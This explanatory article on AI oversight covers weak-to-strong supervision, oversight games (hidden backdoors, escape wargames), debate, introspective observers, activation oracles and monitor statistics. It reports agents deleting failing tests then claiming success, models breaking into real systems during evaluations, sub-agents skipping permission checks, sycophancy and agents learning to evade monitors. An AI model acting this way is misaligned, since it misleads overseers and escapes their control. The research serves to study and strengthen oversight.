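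A program with a concealed flaw is the opposite case to the Sudoku. A single input can prove that the program is bad by making it misbehave, but cannot prove that it is good. An agent that knows about the flaw could supply such an input but has no reason to. A comment on Arbital's entry calls this the harder part of the problem, because an honest agent can often justify good work, but the overseer needs a way to obtain the arguments against bad work.

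The overseer could refuse to approve anything it doesn't understand. That would be safe, but it would block some actions that work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and a stronger agent is useful partly because it finds such actions. The overseer could also read the agent's reasoning, which might mention the painting or the flaw. This is Arbital's own suggestion, but it requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks, and so to have a partial model of the agent. That model has to cover what the agent knows about this particular action, but it could be useless for predicting the agent's next action.

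### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In training, a weak model can supervise a stronger one without predicting what it will do, because the weak model only has to label examples. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from smaller models that had already learned the task. The large models ended up more accurate than the smaller ones that supervised them, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

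The original explanation is that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge and imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. Goel and colleagues tested whether the student also gains knowledge that only the supervisor had. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
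|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling, combining the knowledge of both | 89.2% |

Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between gain and similarity, as measured by CAPA. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is far better than the untrained student has more to teach it and also resembles it less. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

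Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of it may be ordinary variation, because two training runs of the same model don't produce exactly the same mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% correctly, so they didn't repeat most of their supervisors' errors.

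A supervisor that can improve a student may still judge it poorly afterwards. The trained students were 3.3 points more accurate than their supervisors, so when only one of the two answered a question correctly, it was more often the student. If the supervisor then monitored the student by flagging every answer it disagreed with, it would raise more false alarms than correct flags on those questions.

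### Oversight as a game

The students in these experiments had no reason to mislead their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the adversarial case by turning oversight into a game between a monitor, called the Guard, and a model that tries to defeat it, called Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

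P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini has a chance of 1/11, or 9%.

Each model also has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play the game at all. Skill then rises steadily with general ability, until the model plays so well that extra ability makes no difference. A simple counting game with a known best strategy roughly followed this pattern. They then ran four games closer to real oversight:

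| Game | Guard's task | What happened as general ability rose | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
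| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, Houdinis barely changed | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate is only an apparent exception, because its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

The last column estimates the success of nested oversight, not how often a weak Guard beat a strong Houdini. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings, calculated the chance of success for up to 20 steps, and reported the best result. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

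An invented game shows how extra steps can help. Houdini is 800 points above the Guard in general ability but only 200 points above it in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If the two had equal general ability, the Guard would therefore be 600 points ahead. Short steps let each Guard keep most of that advantage:

| Number of steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
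|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |

If a game favours Houdini even when both models have equal general ability, a single oversight step appears to work best, because each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail.

The estimates for the four real games are uncertain. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and multiplying the results assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The 10.0% for Backdoor Code also looks pessimistic, given that even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better at this game mainly because their hidden faults were more likely to work. Among working faults, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect. The faults were also simpler than those in real attacks, and all the models were prompted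 to play their roles.

The games require different amounts of foresight. In Backdoor Code, the Guard reads a finished program, which is a property check. In Wargames, both sides submit their plans for the month before a narrator decides what happens, so a good Guard has to anticipate Houdini's plan. The two estimates are nearly the same, but the games differ in too many other ways for this to show whether checking or forecasting works better for a weak monitor.

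### Debate and confirmation bias

Debate is one way to get arguments against an agent's bad work when the agent would not volunteer them. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. If the is_prime function has a concealed flaw, the copy arguing against the function has a reason to produce an input that exposes the flaw. The judge then only has to run the function on that input and doesn't need to find the flaw or predict anything.

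The method depends on the debaters really opposing each other, and on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, stronger judges did better on three of four sets of questions, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. On the fourth set, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability mattered much.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one strong model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues review this work in *Confirmation bias* (2025). In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell. A judge who always defers to a consultant is right half the time, but a real agent is usually right, so deferring to it is far more tempting.

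It also makes deference hard to beat. Suppose an agent answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge who always accepts its answers is right 75% of the time. If the judge instead overturns a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the right ones, its accuracy becomes

0.75 + 0.25a − 0.75b,

which is an improvement only if a is more than three times b. A judge who rejects 10% of the right answers has to catch more than 30% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a has to be more than 19 times b, so a judge who rejects even 6% of the right answers can't improve on deference at all.

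Recchia and colleagues tested people in this situation. The participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people assessed its answers to difficult questions, of which it got 75% right. All could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

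In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and checked them online. Some had the model's advice on how to do the research. Participants with and without this advice became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after checking them. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would produce this result. A monitor that gathers more evidence may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate.

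In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. The result seemed encouraging, but when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may have come from people using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This works only while the person knows things that the model doesn't, and it doesn't help them recognise the model's errors on anything else.

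These judges were people, and the model they assessed is now three years old. AI monitors may be more or less prone to confirmation bias than people, and they can improve in ways that people can't, such as by using extra computation to examine the agent's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a judge should ideally not know which answer the model favours. An overseer can arrange this in a debate, but this is much harder when a monitor reviews an agent's actions, because the actions usually show what the agent decided.

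## Whether better prediction makes a better monitor

A study from November 2026 scored six methods on how well they forecast an agent and how well they monitored it, and found only a weak link between the two. The best forecaster came third at monitoring, and a method that forecast poorly came second. If overseeing an agent is mostly a matter of modelling it, the better forecasters should also have been the better monitors.

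### Oversight as predicting experiments

The most ambitious case for prediction is Transluce's July 2026 plan to train an oversight model on the results of experiments on a single agent. Each question from the overseer is turned into a program that experiments on the agent, and the model learns to predict the program's output.

Transluce's main example is the question of when an agent underperforms on purpose. The program works as follows:

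1. Take a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems that might appear in a capability test.
2. Have another model write 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. Run the agent on each task twice, once as written and once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation.
4. Have a judge model rate the technical skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
5. Subtract the average rating with the label from the average without it. Print whether this gap is above 1.5, and then print the description.

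The description comes last because a language model predicts text from the text before it. A model trained on many of these records can start from "gap above 1.5: true" and continue with a description, which is its guess at a kind of task on which the agent underperforms. The model samples from P(description | gap > 1.5), which is proportional to P(gap > 1.5 | description) × P(description). P(description) reflects how often each description appears in the training data, and Transluce warns that an unnatural mix of inputs would lead to poor guesses.

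Transluce hypothesizes that every well-defined oversight question can take this form, and supports this with worked examples, including hidden goals and chains of thought that don't affect the answer. This form is attractive because running a program always reveals its true output, so nobody has to label the training data. Transluce plans to collect about 100,000 programs based on published research and run each on about 10,000 inputs.

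A program's true output can still be the wrong answer to the overseer's question. For example, the safety label might make the agent more cautious, and the judge might rate cautious answers as less skilled. Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The gap between two averages of 20 ratings then has a standard error of 2 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.63, so an agent that never underperforms would still show a gap above 1.5 on about 9 kinds of task in every 1,000. If an agent really underperforms on only 3 in 1,000, most of the positive results would be due to chance.

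Running the program again on fresh tasks would expose most of these false positives, and the plan allows for this. The finished assistant would use prediction to narrow the search, giving the overseer a program and some inputs to try. A person would then run the program again on those inputs to settle the answer.

Transluce also expects prediction to improve before it becomes useful. In the first stage of the plan, prediction error should fall smoothly from the start, while success at finding the hardest behaviours stays at zero. The July plan contains no results. Steinhardt (2026) presented the first results that September in a talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, from oversight models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

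### An observer inside the agent

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests a smaller version of the idea. The agent is Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and the researchers trained an observer into the same network. The observer answers questions about what the agent did or will do, and the agent never sees the questions or the answers.

The first stage of training used about 50,000 examples, half of them forecasts. For each forecast, the researchers sampled five of the agent's responses to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a question whose answer fitted at least four of them. The observer had to answer the question from the prompt alone. In one example, it had to predict the phrase the agent would use to begin solving a word problem about rowing.

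The other half concerned behaviour that the observer could see. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and asked questions a reviewer might ask about its response. The observer saw the response but not the instruction, so it had to explain the behaviour from the evidence.

The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering, and every question required a prediction. Some asked how often a behaviour would occur after an edit to the prompt. If the observer predicted a rate of p and the measured rate was y, its reward was 1 − (p − y)². Others asked which of several descriptions would fit the agent's next response. The wrong options described what four other models had written, so knowing how AI models generally respond was not enough. In both stages, the researchers also trained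 the network to keep the agent's behaviour close to the original.

They then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted:

| Test | What the monitor has to decide | Source of the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Whether the agent's verdict on a personal dispute would change if the user had given no opinion | Runs with and without the opinion | 1,500 |
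| Lies under pressure | Whether the agent gave the answer it believed after the user mentioned a harmful purpose | Runs with and without the harmful purpose | 146 |
| Reward hacking | Whether a coding action should go ahead | GPT-5.5's review of runs on impossible tests | 40 |
| False claims | Whether the agent lied about having run code or being human | Checks by other models | 400 |
| Value leakage | Whether an estimate would shift if something irrelevant, such as a donation, depended on it | Runs with and without the condition | 262 |

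In one value leakage case, the agent estimates that the world's giraffes have 175.5 million spots in total. The monitor has to predict what would happen if an estimate above that number sent money to a bad cause. Under that condition, the agent's estimates shifted downwards.

### Reading activations

The researchers compared the observer with other methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic reports that such oracles can uncover secrets fine-tuned into a model, such as the hidden word in a game of Taboo.

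Activation oracles have been less reliable on ordinary models. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports that an early oracle had an AUC of only 0.55 when predicting which of two answers a model was about to give. When asked what number a model would output for a simple sum, the oracle repeated the same few numbers whatever the problem, even for 1 + 1. An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, in which case its answer adds no information beyond what is in the transcript.

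Some of the poor results came from the choice of score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that an oracle that tended to answer "no" had an accuracy of 0.50 on a sycophancy test, the same as guessing. But its probabilities usually ranked the sycophantic cases above the others, with an AUROC of 0.83.

### Forecasting and monitoring side by side

The observer study measured forecasting with 489 multiple-choice questions about the topic, opening words, degree of commitment, examples and format of responses the agent had not yet written. The next table shows each method's forecasting score and its average AUROC on the five monitoring tests, without reasoning.

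| Method | Forecasting accuracy | Monitoring AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.71 | 0.796 |
| Observer | 0.63 | 0.907 |
| Asking the agent about itself | 0.58 | 0.776 |
| The agent's model, reading the transcript as an outsider | 0.50 | 0.793 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.48 | 0.828 |
| Outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.43 | 0.647 and 0.684 |
| Agent trained to answer similar questions in the first person | Not tested | 0.877 |
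| Agent trained on general examples of honesty | Not tested | 0.864 |

The activation oracle beat GLM-5.3 by 23 points at forecasting but did worse than it at monitoring. Across the six methods with both scores, the Spearman correlation between forecasting and monitoring ranks is about 0.49. This comes from the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 18, which gives 1 − 108/210.

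The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only six points. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this high would still occur 18% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the outside models, which came last on both measures. Without them, the correlation across the other five methods is 0.1.

The forecasting ranking is also questionable. The test questions came from the same source as some of the activation oracle's training data, and a fifth of that training consisted of predicting this kind of response. The two columns also use different scores, and Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy result shows that accuracy can fail to reflect the information a method has.

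A more basic problem is that the forecasting test covers ordinary features of a response, such as whether a joke will start with a greeting, while some of the monitoring tests require counterfactual predictions, as described in the first section. For the sycophancy question, the monitor must predict what the agent would have concluded without the user's opinion, and for the value leakage question, how the agent's estimates would shift.

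The observer's advantage was also largest on these two tests. Its AUROC for sycophancy was 0.863, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a smaller set of 400 cases. On false claims, which a reader can often recognise from the transcript, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the observer 0.984. Modelling the agent seems to have helped most when the answer depended on behaviour that the transcript didn't contain.

### Does practice at forecasting help?

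The study also compared observers trained on different tasks, which is more direct evidence than a ranking of unrelated methods. An observer trained only to forecast had an average monitoring AUROC of 0.878. One trained only to explain observed behaviour scored 0.890, and one trained on an equal mix of the two scored 0.904 (0.907 in an appendix).

Forecasting practice seems to improve monitoring, since the same model scored only 0.776 to 0.793 before any of this training. But much of the gain may not come from learning about this particular agent, since general honesty training on another model's answers produced a score of 0.864, or 0.884 with a special prompt. The differences between the three observers could also be due to chance, because they are small and two of the five tests have only 40 and 146 cases.

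The second stage, which consisted entirely of predictions, raised the observer's AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823. That roughly matched GLM-5.3's 0.822 with reasoning but was still well below the observer's score without reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about the agent and how much came from learning to reason in this format and state a sensible probability.

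What a model is trained to predict may matter more than how much training it gets. Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles to predict text before or after a given point. Training on text the agent had written, instead of ordinary web text, raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. New training questions about what the agent would go on to write in its chain of thought produced a larger gain, to 0.310. A language model had chosen these questions to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone.

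The observer study attributes part of the observer's success to its shared weights, because two larger models trained on the same data did much worse. This comparison is less convincing than the size of the gap suggests, because both models also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on this agent. Something may have gone wrong in their training. The researchers required a model to put at least 95% of its probability on the permitted answers, and one of the two failed to do this in every case in one half of the value leakage test.

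All of these results come from one agent that answered without reasoning. The researchers did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads a chain of thought, and they did not test agents with hidden objectives. They also balanced the test sets, so in the test of lies under pressure they kept all 73 lies but only 73 of the 3,983 honest answers. A monitor with an AUROC near the observer's 0.814 on this test might catch two-thirds of the lies while flagging a fifth of the honest answers. On the full set, it would flag about 49 lies and 797 honest answers.

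Training the observer also changed the agent, despite the effort to prevent this. Every other method monitored the new agent better on average, and the score for asking it directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The observer's own score fell slightly, from 0.907 to 0.899. When the researchers sampled new responses to some of the training prompts, only 70% of the forecasts the observer had learned and 34% of the statements about observed behaviour still applied. If later training made the agent deceptive, the observer might also become less reliable, because they share weights. The researchers advise against training the agent on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade them.

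### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual predictions, where the observer had its biggest advantage, are the subject of CHIVE, the method that Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it:

1. Run the agent 30 times on each of thousands of prompts.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
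3. Let that model run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, reruns the agent and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

One of its cases is the random-number function from the first section, whose parameter names, "max" and "min", misled the agent about its range. Further experiments narrowed down the cause. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", the agent still made the error 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters did only reduced the error rate from 87% to 73%.

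Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a prediction test. A predictor reads the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. In some conditions it can also consult one of three tools that read the agent's activations. Besides activation oracles, these were natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, and sparse autoencoders, which break it down into labelled features. All three had helped in earlier audits of models with deliberately implanted quirks. The table gives AUROC over 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B:

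| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. An implanted quirk often shows up in activations as an unexpected concept, such as a secret word that the prompt never mentions. In CHIVE's cases, both the cause and the behaviour are usually visible in the transcript already, and the predictor has to determine whether one leads to the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

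Sometimes a tool's output misled the predictor. Gemma once made a function call to look up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

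Training was more useful than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of edits, then tested it on a sycophancy task it had not practised, asking whether its answer would change if the user's opinion were removed. Before training, it predicted a change in every case. Afterwards, it identified 82% of the cases where the answer would change and raised false alarms in 9% of the others, compared with 67% and 12% for Claude Opus 4.8. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved only from 0% to 11%, with no false alarms. Sycophancy is defined by what the agent would have done without the user's opinion, so training a model to predict counterfactuals directly trains it to check for sycophancy.

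Karvonen and colleagues did this kind of training with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving both models the same records of each one's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result conflicts with the observer study's explanation for its outside models' poor scores, and adds to the mixed results of the earlier self-prediction studies.

### When bad acts are rare

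CHIVE leaves out behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, because measuring rarer behaviour takes more runs. The observer's forecasting practice also left out rarer behaviour, because each answer had to fit at least four of five responses. Neither tests how well a model predicts behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, yet many of the acts an overseer most wants to catch are at least that rare.

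High accuracy is easy to achieve on rare acts and means very little. Suppose the is_prime agent tampers with the test in 10 of 1,000 runs. A forecaster that always predicts "no tampering" is right 99% of the time and misses every bad run. The monitor from the first section, which flags 80% of bad runs and 10% of honest ones, is right less often but far more useful:

| System | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 | Bad runs caught out of 10 |
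|---|---|---|
| Forecaster that always predicts honesty | 990 | 0 |
| Monitor that reads the completed run | 899 | 8 |

Asking for probabilities only partly solves the problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve tampering. Forecaster A gives every run a 1% chance of tampering, which is correct on average. Forecaster B has learned that all 10 bad runs come from a group of 50 with a certain kind of prompt, so it gives each of those 50 a 20% chance and the rest 0%.

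| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting a forecast above 50% as "will tamper" | 99% | 99% |
| Average squared error | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.98 |

B has learned almost everything useful to an overseer, but its accuracy is the same as A's and its squared error is only 0.0019 lower. In a test that also covers opening words and format, a slight improvement on those common features would outweigh this difference. A developer who chose between forecasters by average score could easily pick the one that is worse at predicting misconduct.

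Even B's predictions don't show which of the 50 suspicious runs will go wrong. Stopping all of them would prevent 10 bad acts and interrupt 40 harmless runs. If the developer can undo the edit, it makes more sense to let all 50 continue and compare the test file before and after each run, which would show exactly which 10 went wrong.

Transluce's plan faces the same difficulty during training. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs would appear about once in each program's records, so a model could predict the records very well and still hardly ever produce an example of the behaviour. Transluce acknowledges that training on predictions alone is unlikely to find such rare behaviours, and proposes a further stage of reinforcement learning. The oversight model would repeatedly suggest cases and receive feedback on how often they produced the behaviour, with a bonus for cases that a judge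 confirms.

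## Choosing a monitor for the behaviour to be caught

Modelling the agent helped the observer most when the verdict depended on what the agent would have done with a different prompt. A developer should therefore first identify the behaviour the monitor has to catch, and model the agent only if no easier method would catch that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Example | What to do | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
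| Visible rule violation | The agent edits a test file | Check the action, or compare the files before and after | Tool calls and files |
| Wrong work with a cheap test | The agent returns a wrong matrix product | Run the test | The finished work, and a test the agent could not see in advance |
| Wrong work without a cheap test | The agent writes a program with a concealed flaw | Read the reasoning, and question the agent about it | The chain of thought, and a way to put questions to the agent |
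| Behaviour that depends on a hidden cue | The agent approves a proof because the user sounds confident | Resample with and without the cue, using forecasts to choose which cues to try | The full prompt, and the ability to run the agent |
| Harm that the overseer must prevent | The agent emails customer records to an outside address | Check each action before it runs, and forecast only where this check would come too late | The power to hold or block actions, and the record of the run so far |

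Some incidents fit more than one row. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) searched 8,600 real coding sessions for misbehaviour. In one of them, an agent updating a set of tests deleted a failing one, then said it had converted the tests. Comparing the old and new files would reveal the deletion. The agent's reasoning mentions the removed test, which shows that the agent knew about the deletion when it claimed success. A developer who only wants to restore the test needs just the comparison, but one who wants to know whether the agent misreports its work also needs the reasoning.

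The table's third row depends on agents continuing to reason in readable text. After interviewing 25 experts, Taylor and colleagues concluded that the conditions current oversight relies on are likely to weaken unless developers intervene. UK AISI counts more than twenty ways this could happen. One is a switch to models that reason entirely in their internal state, though the experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Resampling is vulnerable because models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a rerun that looks like a test may not show what the agent does in ordinary use. Comparing files would still work despite either change.

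### One bad action in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that detects 80% of bad actions and flags 1% of harmless ones will catch 80 bad actions and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flags will be correct, and a person spending five minutes on each will need about 840 hours to review them all.

Raising the threshold for flagging a case would reduce false alarms but increase misses. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) consistently found this trade-off when they tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 cases.

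Adding a second monitor can give better results. Suppose it has the same two error rates as the first, and the developer acts either only when both monitors flag an action or when at least one does. The results depend on how often both monitors err on the same action. The table uses the formula for joint errors from the section on similarity and assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

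| Rule for raising an alarm | Correlation between the monitors' errors | Bad actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | – | 80 | 9,999 |
| Both must flag | 0 | 64 | 100 |
| Both must flag | 0.3 | 69 | 3,070 |
| Either may flag | 0 | 96 | 19,898 |
| Either may flag | 0.3 | 91 | 16,928 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, requiring both to flag an action removes 99% of the false alarms and loses 16 catches. About two flags in five are then correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, thirty times as many false alarms remain as in the independent case, because the second monitor flags many of the same harmless actions. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence. If the first reads the agent's commands, the second could compare files or read the agent's reasoning. The second monitor can be slow and expensive, since it only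 has to examine the 10,079 actions that the first one flagged.

Letting either monitor raise an alarm makes sense when a miss would do serious harm and the response to an alarm, such as pausing the agent for a few seconds while software makes another check, causes little disruption.

Catching common misbehaviour takes less of this. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of sessions, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%. If 2% of a million sessions were bad, the single monitor above would catch 16,000 bad sessions and raise 9,800 false alarms, so most of its flags would be correct.

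Anthropic had to search for something far rarer. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases:

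1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first scan is a property check that requires no model of the agent. It reduced the work by 98%, but the second stage still needed a very low false alarm rate, since even 0.1% would have produced 9,200 false alarms. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how many other incidents were missed. Even if the four were a fair sample, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

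An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents. The search did not cover the transcripts containing the fourth, so a more accurate monitor reading the same 141,000 would have missed it too.

### What a sample can catch

Developers often have monitors read only a sample of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates this after-the-fact monitoring from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and code review. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reproduces the sampling rates for the company's internal traffic. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, which read only outputs, and Opus 4.8, which also read prompts.

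| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

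A monitor's chance of catching a bad transcript is the share of transcripts it reads multiplied by its detection rate on those it reads. A monitor that reads 0.2% of transcripts and detects 80% of the bad ones among them catches one bad transcript in 625. But if the agent misbehaves in the same way in 1,000 transcripts, the monitor has an 80% chance of catching at least one. Sampling therefore suits a developer who wants to learn about an agent's tendencies, but works badly against a single disastrous act. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

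In another incident, an employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The monitors read none of this, so Anthropic learned of it only from the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, adds that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents.

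### When the agent changes

Comparing two files requires no assumptions about the agent, so the comparison works just as well after the agent is updated. The developer has to revise it only when the job changes, for example when the agent gets a tool that stores files elsewhere. A monitor that has learned the agent's habits can become outdated with every update. If the monitor and the agent share weights, training the monitor can also change those habits, which is one reason *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* kept the agent's behaviour close to the original.

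Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations of itself can partly keep up with such changes. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and prompts that contained a cue, such as a hint about the answer:

1. Record the original model's answers with and without the cue. From each pair, write the correct explanation, such as "without the hint, the answer would change from A to B".
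2. Train the model to give these explanations, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers.
3. The answers shift somewhat anyway, so record them again and write a new set of correct explanations.
4. Compare what the trained model says about itself with both sets.

The model had trained only on the old explanations, but its own explanations fitted its new behaviour better. Where the old and new sets disagreed, its explanations matched the new one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for verdicts on personal disputes and 63% for refusals.

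A likely reason is that explaining the behaviour and producing it came to use the same computation. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

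The explanations also reflected changes in behaviour caused by other training. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its behaviour on the nonsense questions, without having seen any explanations of that behaviour. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining it. In further tests, explanations reflected the changes caused by training on ordinary chat data and by training on warm, sympathetic replies, which makes models more sycophantic.

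The effect depended on how many of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of them, the effect appeared if at least 70% matched, and accuracy collapsed when only 60% did. The 70% is not a general threshold, because Qwen still learned to explain itself from explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, only 53% of which were also true of Qwen. Its accuracy was 69% instead of 88%. Each model learned only one narrow task, so the results don't show that a general-purpose observer would keep up with an updated agent.

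A developer can test for this after each update by running the new agent on a few edited prompts and comparing the results with the monitor's predictions. For a monitor that is right about 80% of the time, 200 comparisons would measure its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points.

### Why flags should not become rewards

Training an agent with a penalty each time a monitor flags cheating can teach the agent to evade the monitor.

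Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point for a flag. Honest work passes 20% of the time and never raises a flag, so it earns 0.2 points on average. Open cheating always passes, but the monitor flags it 80% of the time, so it also earns 0.2. If the agent happens to find a way of cheating that always passes but is flagged only half the time, it will earn 0.5 on average, and training will make that kind of cheating more common.

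The penalty also makes the monitor's flag rate an unreliable measure of cheating. If the agent switches from open cheating to less obvious cheating, the flag rate falls from 80% to 50%, which looks like progress even though the agent cheats just as often. Discarding flagged runs from the training data has a similar effect, because unflagged cheating is still rewarded. It is safer to use flags to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, such as those with faulty tests. The developer can also use a separate monitor that has no influence on training to check whether the agent has really improved.

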